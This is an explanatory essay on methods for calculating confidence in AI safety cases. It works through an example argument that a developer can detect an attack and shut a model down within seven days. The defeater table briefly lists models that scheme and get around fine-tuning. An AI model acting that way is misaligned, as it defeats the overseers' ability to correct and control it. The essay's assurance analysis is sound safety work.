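Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim with an unanswered defeater as unsupported, not false, and do the same for every higher claim that depends on it. If monitoring takes two days to notice an attack, (a) is false and the argument for the seven-day claim fails. The seven-day claim could still be true, because the developer might revise the safety case in three days and have the model offline within the week.

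As in GSN, a developer can answer a defeater with a second one and leave the exchange in the file for later reviewers who have the same worry. If the first defeater turns out to be right, the developer has to either change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the problem as a residual doubt.

### Counting the doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation focuses a safety case on defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The author lists them and tries to remove them one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason to think it false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it to safety cases, and engineers have since used it on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

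*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the method's score, a "Baconian probability" of x|y, means that the developer has resolved x of the y defeaters, or doubts, in the argument. If the developer resolves two of the three doubts about (c), the score is 2|3. This doesn't mean that (c) is 67% likely to be true. Confidence is supposed to rise as the developer resolves more doubts, but the method doesn't define by how much.

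The score also treats all doubts as equal. Two safety cases could both score 9|10 even if one's remaining doubt is about a mislabelled log file and the other's is about whether anyone has the authority to order a shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby add that authors could inflate the score by listing many trivially different doubts and resolving them all. Conversely, an honest author who finds a fourth serious doubt about (c) lowers the score from 2|3 to 2|4, even though the developer now understands the system better.

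Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating defeaters like hazards. Safety engineers judge a hazard analysis by whether the method has a good track record and whether the team applied it carefully, not by how many hazards it found. This is a better test than the score, although methods for finding defeaters in AI safety cases don't yet have much of a track record.

### Doubts that remain

Some doubts remain after every attempt to resolve them. Bloomfield and Rushby let a developer accept such a doubt if its risk, meaning the chance of being wrong about it combined with the worst that could then happen, is below a threshold. A risk that exceeds the threshold by itself is "significant", and the developer may not accept it. A "minor" risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Their example is software warnings that a program can't settle and a person has to check by hand, where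 "10 might be OK, but not 100". Minor risks are "manageable" if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. "Negligible" risks are so trivial that even a large number doesn't matter.

Once the developer accepts a doubt, the logical assessment no longer includes it, so the result depends heavily on how the developer grades the risk from each doubt. Claim (a), for instance, leaves a doubt about attacks that monitoring never detects, and the worst outcome of such an attack could be very bad. The developer probably could not grade that risk as minor without a good estimate of how often attacks go undetected. On a strict reading of the rules, the seven-day argument would fail at this point.

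### A hundred claims at 99%

Accepting an uncertain claim as true means rounding its probability up to 100%. One such rounding may be harmless, but a large safety case contains many, and philosophers have known since the 1960s that claims can each be very likely to be true and still be unlikely to all be true together.

Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so anyone who accepts claims at 99% must accept of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but they contradict each other.

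A safety case with a hundred leaf claims resembles the book. If each claim is 99% likely to be true and the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reviewer who accepts each one and follows the logic upwards will accept a top-level claim whose argument probably contains a false premise. If the claims aren't independent, the chance could be as high as 99%, when they are either all true or all false, or as low as zero, as in the lottery. Even the small seven-day argument has this problem at a lower threshold. If a reviewer accepts (a), (b), (c) and the warrant at 90% each, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 66%, so the four taken together as one claim would not pass the 90% threshold.

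*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* mentions neither paradox, but its method could support a reply. The standard for acceptance is indefeasibility, which requires more than a high probability. The claim "this ticket will lose" would not meet that standard, because everyone knows exactly how it could be false and nobody has answered that doubt. Confirmation measures give the same result, because once the reviewer knows the size of the lottery, there is no further evidence to raise the probability that a particular ticket will lose.

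This deals with the lottery paradox but not the preface paradox, in which a writer has good evidence for every statement in a book and has answered every doubt that came to mind, yet the book still contains mistakes. A developer who has worked through a hundred claims just as carefully is in the same position.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a stricter type of confirmation measure. If two independent claims each score above some threshold on such a measure, the claim that both are true does too. One example is the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's measure, 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C), where C is the claim and E is the evidence. Suppose the evidence raises each of a hundred independent claims from 50% to 99%. Each claim then scores 0.986, and so does the claim that all hundred are true. But that combined claim is still only 37% likely. It scores well only because its probability was close to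 zero before the evidence. A board deciding whether to release a model needs to know the 37% figure, so this measure doesn't solve its problem.

The most practical answer comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby would add evidence from use, because regulators who are 90% confident in each of ten aircraft types should expect one of the ten to have a dangerous fault. They explain that someone who is already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and then sees it run for n hours without a failure, can expect about another 10n failure-free hours. Flight tests justify the first few months of service with a small fleet, those months justify a larger fleet, and so on.

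An AI developer could copy part of this by releasing a model to a few users at first. That would help with faults that show up often in ordinary use, but much less with (a), because new kinds of cyberattack are rare. Six months without a reported attack may mean only that nobody tried one or that nobody noticed. The developer may also have replaced the model by then.

So the reply is only partly successful. Deductive steps and a hard search for defeaters help find gaps in an argument and make each claim more likely to be true, but they don't justify ignoring the small doubts that remain once a claim has passed the threshold. To be 95% sure that a hundred independent claims are all true, a reviewer would have to be about 99.95% sure of each, which is far more confidence than a single shutdown test could support.

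Bloomfield and Rushby do let reviewers track those doubts in a separate calculation, but only after the reviewers have judged the argument sound. The original versions of this calculation multiplied the confidence in each claim or added up the doubts. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either version for general use and instead recommended their method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which accounts for how far the sub-claims depend on one another.

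## Can confidence be calculated from the evidence upwards?

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. Usually a reviewer estimates the probability that each leaf claim is true, and a formula combines these estimates, step by step, into a probability for the top-level claim. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose a formula that suits the argument and to get trustworthy estimates for the leaf claims.

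### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Suppose the developer has now rehearsed revising its safety case, so all three sub-claims in the seven-day argument have some evidence. A reviewer is 95% confident in (a), detection within one day, and 90% confident in (b), revision within five days. The reviewer is only 80% confident in (c), shutdown within one day, because executives may hesitate. The reviewer is also 95% confident in the warrant, that the steps follow one another without delay. These figures are illustrative.

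The product method multiplies them:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65

This is the probability that all four statements are true, provided they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the reviewer's confidence in the others.

The sum-of-doubts method starts from the doubt about each statement, which is one minus the confidence in it. The four doubts are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.40, so the method gives a confidence of at least 0.60. In general:

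confidence in the parent claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts), or zero if that is negative

The argument fails only if at least one of the four statements is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. If two statements could both be false, the sum counts that possibility twice and overstates the doubt. This lower limit on confidence holds however the statements are related, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby offered it for correlated claims. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this method also assumes independence.

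In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon, and both methods behave this way. Even if the reviewer became certain of (a), (b) and the warrant, either method would give only 0.80, the confidence in (c).

The two methods nearly agree when doubts are small and drift apart as they grow. Barrett and colleagues gave the seven-day argument much lower figures than the ones above. They also split each sub-claim in two, with one figure for how well the evidence supports it and another for a side-claim, such as the claim that the shutdown test was representative. Together with the warrant, that makes seven figures:

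| Part of the argument | Support from the evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (b) Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (c) Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Warrant | – | 0.8 |

The product is about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero. Zero here means that these figures guarantee no particular level of confidence in the seven-day claim, not that the claim is certainly false.

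Both methods calculate the probability that everything in the argument is true. The claim at the top could still be true if something below it is false, for instance if a quick revision made up for slow detection. Barrett and colleagues treat the probability that everything is true as the probability of the top claim, which may understate how likely that claim is.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a reviewer would have to be in each of the seven parts to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. If all seven have the same confidence p, the sum-of-doubts method requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, and the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%. If the reviewer were only 95% sure of one part, they would have to be certain of the other six to reach 95% overall.

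The researchers think such confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any claim in the fragment. The fragment is also only a small part of the case, and 95% may be too low for a system that could do serious harm. They expect that a complete version of the case could easily score close to zero.

Some of this reflects real weaknesses in the argument, but some arises because the methods give lower confidence to more thorough arguments. Suppose one author splits (c) into two claims, that executives give the order and that engineers carry it out, and a reviewer is 90% confident in each. The product is 0.81. A more careful author notices that someone with the authority to give the order must be reachable at any hour, and adds this as a third claim, in which the reviewer is 95% confident. The product falls to 0.77, although the developer is just as able to shut the model down. In principle,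 the first author's reviewer should have allowed for this danger when setting their confidence, but people rarely allow for dangers they haven't thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to suggest correcting for this by hand, raising the calculated confidence when an argument proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make the result harder to reproduce.

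Bloomfield and Rushby still use the two methods in special cases but no longer recommend them for general use, because the resulting figure for the top-level claim is almost always very low and hardly depends on the shape of the argument. For example, seven numbers have the same product however an author arranges them.

The seven-day argument is one of these, because each stage builds on the one before. The probability that all three stages succeed is:

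P(a and b and c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b)

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the claims are already worded this way. The five days for revision start at detection, and the last day starts when the top-level claim becomes false. If so, multiplying the figures is exactly right even if the claims aren't independent.

This is true only if the reviewer chose the figures with the earlier stages in mind. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may serve all three stages. A developer that detects every attack within a day probably has a capable team, so learning that (a) is true should make the reviewer more confident in (b). If the reviewer's 0.90 was for (b) by itself, and the right figure given (a) is 0.93, the result for the whole argument rises from 0.65 to 0.67. This correction is small, but it would be larger if one weak team were the main reason to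 doubt all three claims.

### Several lines of evidence for one claim

Multiplying confidences makes sense when the parent claim needs every sub-claim. But when two lines of evidence support the same claim, having both should make the reviewer more confident. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) distinguishes "alternative" arguments, where each line supports the claim independently, from "complementary" ones, where each covers only part of it.

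For alternative arguments, the reviewer can multiply the doubts. In an example from Guiochet and colleagues, two lines of evidence give confidences of 0.75 and 0.50. The doubts are 0.25 and 0.50, and their product is 0.125, so the combined confidence is 0.875. Multiplying the confidences instead would give 0.375.

Both kinds could appear under (c). Suppose the developer has the results of an unannounced drill and the record of a real shutdown from last year. Both are evidence that engineers can take the model offline, so if each justifies 90% confidence and they are independent, together they justify 99%. Now suppose the developer has the drill results and the minutes of a meeting where executives agreed to bear the cost of a shutdown. The drill is evidence about the engineers and the minutes are evidence about the executives, and (c) needs both. Under the same assumptions, together they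 justify 81% confidence in (c). A basic GSN diagram could show both pairs the same way, as two circles under one goal.

Multiplying doubts can badly overstate confidence if the lines of evidence share a weakness. For example, an attacker who hides well could escape both the dark-web searches and the shared threat reports behind (a). According to Barrett and colleagues, the benefit of having two sources depends on how often each finds attacks that the other misses.

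Bloomfield and Rushby put the independence of the evidence into a side-claim, but in their example, adding a second favourable analysis lowers the calculated confidence, which it should not do. The developer in the example wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

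The formula wrongly assumes that no support remains if the side-claim fails. Even if the two methods share a weakness, the tests may still justify 95% confidence. The combined confidence is then 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average for arguments that divide up the possible hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. The confidences are 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, and the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the right calculation if exactly one of the three situations will arise and nobody knows which. It is too high if the parent claim is that all three are under control, because confidence in that claim cannot exceed the lowest of the three confidences, which is 80%.

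To compare the formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby apply them all to three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. These are some of the results:

| How the sub-claims support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Multiply the conditional confidences | 0.76 |
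| Each covers one of three equally important situations | Average the confidences | 0.85 |
| Independent lines of evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The third row requires two more figures, a confidence of 0.89 in the second sub-claim if the first is true, and of 0.95 in the third if the first two are true.

Changing the formula raises the result from 0.55 to 0.997. A developer who wants a high figure can therefore gain more by describing the evidence as independent than by collecting better evidence, so reviewers should ask for the reasons behind each formula as well as the figures.

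### Fifty simulated experts

The formulas also need confidence figures for the leaf claims. If a claim only restates a test score, the reviewer can usually set the figure to 1, but the figure for (c) requires a forecast of what people will do.

Barrett and colleagues tried to get such forecasts with the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They lacked the access and time to consult human experts, so they simulated 50 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The simulated experts shared 40 roles, such as a technology futurist and a macroeconomist. The panel answered each question up to five times, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

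The researchers first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened, even though some forecasters could draw on months of later news.

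The panel then estimated how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case would turn out to be a valid objection:

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
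| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers have limited sight of enhancements to the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, and the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. They count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary a lot. But the panel was one model answering under different job titles, so its members probably shared the same blind spots, and repeating the process would reproduce the resulting mistakes.

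The Metaculus test is also weak evidence that the panel can judge defeaters. Metaculus questions have deadlines and definite answers, which the defeater "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" lacks. That defeater is almost certainly true if read literally, because it is only a claim that something may happen. Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of one another, which may mean that the panel had little idea which doubts were more serious.

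The weighting is also questionable, because Delphi panels are meant to let experts learn from one another, and an expert who never changes an answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Disagreement among the experts might be a more useful measure. In the Metaculus test, the panel was wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the pattern is real, a reviewer could use disagreement to identify which figures to distrust.

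Much stronger models were available by the end of 2026, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a current model would forecast. A better model would not fix the vague questions, but a developer could fix them now by asking, for example, how likely it is that a new kind of attack will go unnoticed for more than a day in the coming year. Barrett and colleagues would also like to combine models with human experts, who could add recent information and their knowledge of the field.

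### Implausible results

The calculation may be untrustworthy even when the figures for the leaf claims are good. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are graphs of conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a similar method, which lets a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted, and one used weighted averages.

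Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, and succeeded for 10 of the 12. They then looked for counterexamples, since one is enough to show that a technique doesn't always work. They usually did this by altering the original example, and they found implausible results for nine techniques. They also found that proponents seldom test a technique with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases, and instead present one example with a plausible answer, which can't show that the technique works in general. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

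*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) explains how some of the implausible results arise. A Bayesian network usually needs an estimate of how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false. In the seven-day argument, the reviewer would have to estimate the chance that the model is offline in time even though detection took more than a day. If the reviewer says 50%, the network will still give the conclusion a probability of 50% after someone has proved that (a) is false.

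A figure of 50% might be a reasonable belief about the seven-day claim, because the developer could make up the time, but it is a badly misleading measure of how well the argument supports the claim, because the argument has failed. Nešić and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating only a lower limit, so the reviewer never has to estimate how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false. Their method gave sensible results on the cases that Graydon and Holloway had altered.

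Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method never calculates confidence for an argument with a premise known to be false, because reviewers must first judge the argument sound. They also say that their new method is not subject to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That would remove one objection, but a method can avoid every known counterexample and still lack the experiments and historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

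Bloomfield and Rushby also make more modest claims for the figures than some critics assume. The *Confidence Measures* slides rule out using the figures for overall decisions, but assessors can use them to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments. Clarissa, a software tool for Assurance 2.0, calculates the sum of doubts and colours each part of the diagram according to the confidence in it.

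Barrett and colleagues give an example of such a comparison, using the argument with a product of 0.17. The developer has time to investigate only one of two doubts. Showing that attacks don't stay hidden for weeks would raise the product to 0.25, while showing that staff would follow the shutdown procedure under pressure would raise it only to 0.20. This suggests investigating the hidden attacks first, whether or not 0.17 is a sensible figure for the whole argument.

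The researchers go on to build a priority score from these gains. They add the gain to the probability that the doubt is valid, then divide by the effort needed to investigate it:

- Hidden attacks: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38
- Ignored procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The gains from the safety case are so small beside the other figures that they hardly affect the score. Without them, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the ranking would be the same. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise developers to test how much the weights matter. In this example, the developer could have ranked the doubts without calculating anything from the argument.

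A developer could compare two versions of the seven-day argument that differ only in their evidence for (c). Comparing different arguments needs more care, because the product and the sum of doubts both favour arguments with fewer claims. An argument that leaves out awkward details may therefore score higher than one that includes them.

Avoiding numbers has dangers too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would perform in the cold. The numbers made it easier to ignore the engineers' well-founded concern.

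Most practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. In the interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners viewed these methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that a single number could reliably capture the qualitative information in a leaf claim, and some did not trust the results. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully estimate the probabilities. The sample is small, but the practitioners' doubts are much the same as those in the research.

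### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A single probability also doesn't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. A reviewer might be 50% confident in (c) because the developer has never held a shutdown drill, or because it has held 20 and half of them failed. The developer should hold a drill in the first case and fix the procedure in the second.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep these cases apart. They give each claim and piece of evidence three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

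- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no drills, belief and disbelief are both zero and uncertainty is 1. With ten successes and ten failures, belief and disbelief are both about 0.45 and uncertainty is 0.09. Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Where there are no results to count, experts can choose from verbal categories that convert into the three numbers.

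The method is "compositional": confidence in the whole argument follows from its parts and the links between them. For each step, the argument's author states whether the parent claim needs all the sub-claims or just one, or whether several sources support the same claim, and each option has its own formula. Recording these choices in the argument is probably the method's most useful addition, because GSN leaves them to the reader's judgement, so a reviewer who disagrees with a calculation may not know which choice to challenge.

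Each link also has its own warrant, which is a pair of judgements about how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false. In a worked example, Herd and colleagues give every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true. When the premise is false, they assume complete disbelief in the conclusion, which avoids giving a failed argument a high score. Even with total belief in all the evidence, the belief in the top-level goal is only 0.86. The other 0.14 is uncertainty from the links, so better evidence of the same kind would not reduce it. With more realistic evidence, the result is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

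The inputs to this example are illustrative, so it shows how the calculation works but does not test whether the results are accurate. The method also requires many judgements from reviewers. The seven-day argument would have four links, one from the evidence to each of the three sub-claims and one from the sub-claims together to the main claim. Reviewers would make two judgements for each link and one for each of the three pieces of evidence, for a total of 11 judgements, each with three numbers.

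Herd and colleagues leave the problem of shared evidence largely unsolved. They have a formula for averaging dependent sources that support the same claim, but their formulas for combining different claims assume that the evidence doesn't overlap. They acknowledge that this assumption is often false, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset or the same AI model. In the seven-day argument, the revision rehearsal and the shutdown drill might both have involved the developer's most experienced staff. If those people left, the reviewer would have to lower the confidence in (b) and (c) separately, because the calculation doesn't connect them.

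## How do weighted-influence graphs differ from goal trees?

A weighted-influence graph can show that (b) and (c) both depend on the same experienced staff, which a goal tree can't. Each link has a sign, which shows whether one factor raises or lowers another, and a number, which shows how strongly. A factor can be a claim, a piece of evidence or a fact about the world, and it can influence several others anywhere in the argument. "Experienced staff stay" would have positive links to (b) and (c), and "a shutdown would cost the company a large contract" would have a negative link to (c).

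In a GSN tree, the sub-goals either establish the goal above them or fail to. In a weighted graph, each factor contributes an amount, so weak evidence can count for a little, but someone has to choose all the numbers and a rule for combining them.

### Belief in the evidence and strength of the link

Each piece of evidence needs one number for how far the reviewer believes it and another for how strongly it would support the claim if it were right. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of a complex algorithm that a developer claims is correct. The developer is 90% confident that staff ran the tests and recorded the results properly. But no finite set of tests is likely to cover everything the algorithm could do, so the link from the tests to the claim has a strength of only 0.17. There is also a formal proof, but nobody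 has checked it fully, so belief in it is only 50%. Its link has a strength of 1 because a correct proof would settle the question by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues combine these numbers in a Bayesian network. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every true/false combination of its inputs. A claim with ten inputs needs 1,024 entries, which are impractical to estimate by hand. Two standard formulas, noisy-OR and noisy-AND, calculate the table from one strength per link and one extra number, the leakage.

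Noisy-OR is for evidence that supports a claim independently:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × ∏(1 − xᵢvᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the belief in the i-th piece of evidence, vᵢ is the strength of its link, and ∏ means multiplying the brackets for all the pieces together. The leakage k is the confidence in the claim apart from this evidence. With k = 0, the algorithm example gives:

1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1) ≈ 0.58

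If an expert checks the proof and belief in it rises to 0.90, the result rises to about 0.92. Complete certainty about the tests would raise the result only to 0.585, so the developer should pay for the expert rather than for more checks on the test records.

Confidence in the evidence is easy to confuse with the strength of its link to the claim. Hobbs and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has handled traffic lights well over many hours in the United States and Europe, and then meets a horizontal light with square lamps in Québec. They treat this as a loss of confidence in the evidence, but the driving records are as accurate as before. The new light instead weakens the link from those records to the claim that the car can handle traffic lights in general. Noisy-OR gives the same answer either way, because it uses only the product of the two numbers. But the developer needs to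 know which number fell, because the remedy here is to drive in more places, and checking the old records would not help.

Noisy-AND is for a claim that needs all its sub-claims:

confidence = (1 − k) × ∏(1 − (1 − xᵢ)vᵢ)

The strength vᵢ is now how much the parent claim is weakened if only that sub-claim is false, and k is the doubt that remains even if every sub-claim is true. In the seven-day argument, k is the doubt about the warrant, so 95% confidence in the warrant makes k 0.05. If every strength is 1, the formula multiplies the confidences, and the earlier figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, with this k, again give 0.65.

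But missing one deadline doesn't necessarily break the seven-day limit, since a quick revision can make up for slow detection. If the reviewer thinks each failure would break the limit only half the time, the strengths are 0.5 and the result is 0.79, which is probably a better forecast than 0.65. But strengths of 0.5 also bring back the problem Nešić and colleagues found in earlier Bayesian networks, because if someone proved (a) false, the result for the seven-day claim would still be 0.41.

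### One approver, many reports

Hobbs and colleagues became interested in links between branches of the tree after a problem with a safety case already in use. A piece of test equipment turned out to have been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. Those tests were in many different branches, and the tree recorded no connection between them.

The researchers studied such connections using an example safety case for a railway control system. The system reads a train's speed and position, works out how fast the train may go, and applies power or brakes. A separate monitor stops the train if it detects an unsafe command. The safety case has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. The researchers labelled the evidence with details such as who wrote each document, who approved it and when, and which equipment the staff used. A program then searched the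 labels for suspicious patterns.

The program flagged a 29-page report because an approver named Jane Green had signed it off 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission, which it counted as too fast for a proper review. The program then lowered the confidence in everything else she had approved. Because she had approved almost all of the verification reports, confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68%.

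The decimal places mean little, because Hobbs and colleagues treat confidence levels as starting points to vary rather than as accurate values, and they do not state how far the program lowered confidence in each report. The case is also artificial, though they consider it realistic. Still, a project manager would want to know that most of the confidence in a safety case depended on one person, and could ask a second engineer to check some of her reviews.

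A tree doesn't show this because it includes only the connections its author drew. GSN lets two branches share a report, but these were different reports with the same name on the cover page. The usual sensitivity analysis would also miss it, because it changes one item at a time and each report may matter little by itself.

The same thing can happen in the seven-day argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the experienced staff stay. Confidence in (b) is 95% if they stay and 70% if they leave, and confidence in (c) is 90% if they stay and 40% if they leave. The averages are 90% and 80%, the same figures the reviewer gave before, so the tree looks the same. If (b) and (c) are otherwise independent, a Bayesian network with a node for the staff gives the seven-day claim a confidence of 0.67 overall but only 0.25 if they leave, a figure that can't be worked out from the averages in the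 tree.

Hobbs and colleagues found entering the labels by hand tedious and suggest taking them from the company's document system. They also admit that staff could easily defeat the check on approval times by leaving a report unread for two days before signing it.

### Contribution weights in requirements engineering

Software designers use a kind of weighted graph, written in the Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL), to compare designs when aims such as security and low cost conflict. A link in GRL can carry a "contribution" weight from −100 to 100. If an AI developer were choosing between an automatic shutdown and one that a committee has to approve, the automatic version might have a weight of +80 towards "fast shutdown" and −40 towards "reliable service for customers". A safety case tree would normally leave out the second link, because its purpose is to argue for safety, not to find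 the best compromise.

The designer gives scores to the items at the bottom of the graph, and software works out the rest. In the GRL editor jUCMNav, the program file *QuantitativeGRLStrategyAlgorithm*, by sghanava and gunterm, uses this rule:

contribution = weight × score of the source / 100

The program adds up the contributions to each goal and limits the total to between −100 and 100 or between 0 and 100, depending on the scale. If a goal has parts, the program first takes the lowest of their scores when the goal needs all of them, or the highest when one is enough, and then adds the contributions. Finally, a goal that depends on something else cannot score higher than the thing it depends on.

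GRL scores measure how well a design satisfies a goal, not the probability that it will. A score of 60 for "fast shutdown" could mean that the shutdown is certain to happen but only fairly fast, whereas confidence of 0.60 in (c) means the shutdown may well take more than a day. A developer who put GRL scores into a safety case without explaining the difference could badly mislead its readers.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the GRL standard, which gives calculation rules only as examples in an appendix. Amyot (2015) lists seven rules. The same diagram can therefore get different scores depending on a software setting.

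### Supporters and attackers

Quantitative bipolar argumentation comes from research on how computers can weigh the two sides of a debate. Every argument has a starting score between 0 and 1. Other arguments may support or attack it, and their own scores determine how far they move it. In the version used by *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), an argument with starting score θ and only supporters ends up with:

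1 − (1 − θ) × ∏(1 − score of each supporter)

This is noisy-OR with the starting score as the leakage and every link at full strength. If the argument has only attackers, the formula is:

θ × ∏(1 − score of each attacker)

A common rule for arguments with both is DF-QuAD. It calculates the difference

g = ∏(1 − score of each attacker) − ∏(1 − score of each supporter)

and moves the starting score that fraction of the way towards 1 if g is positive, or towards 0 if g is negative. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) also puts weights on the links, by multiplying each supporter's or attacker's score by the weight of its link.

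Suppose claim (c) starts at 0.5. The shutdown test supports it with a score of 0.8, and the doubt about staff under pressure attacks it with a score of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, g = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and (c) rises to 0.60. A rival rule, quadratic energy, calculates g by adding the supporters' scores and subtracting the attackers'. This also gives 0.2, but the rule moves (c) only g²/(1 + g²) of the way to 1, so (c) rises to just 0.52. If an unannounced drill adds a second supporter at 0.8, quadratic energy now gives the higher score, 0.75 compared with 0.68 under DF-QuAD.

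The rules also differ in whether extra evidence always affects the score. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), only quadratic energy satisfies "strict monotonicity", which roughly means that a stronger supporter always raises the score and a stronger attacker always lowers it. Under DF-QuAD, once one supporter has a score of 1, the supporters' product is zero, so further supporters make no difference.

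A bipolar graph gives a claim a score while objections to it are still open, which is useful in an early draft. Assurance 2.0, by contrast, treats a claim as unsupported while it has an unanswered defeater.

But it also allows enough favourable evidence to outweigh a fatal objection. Suppose executives have already refused one order to shut a model down, and this attacks (c) with a score of 0.9. Two supporters with scores of 0.9 each would be enough for DF-QuAD to raise (c) from its starting score of 0.5 to 0.545. A regulator should not accept that, because no number of smooth drills makes up for executives who won't give the order.

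Nobody appears to have published an AI safety case that uses bipolar argumentation. It has been applied in other fields, for example in *Dispute resolution in legal mediation with quantitative argumentation* (2024). The AI examples from Clymer and colleagues, Goemans and colleagues, and Barrett and colleagues don't use GRL either, so there is no direct evidence on how well either method would work for frontier AI.

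### What does a weight mean?

Noisy-OR makes most sense when the links are causes. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who is in danger if a nurse gives the wrong drug or the wrong dose. The strength of each link is how often that mistake leads to harm, which a hospital could measure by counting cases. But tests don't cause an algorithm to be correct, so it is hard to see what anyone could count to check the figure of 0.17.

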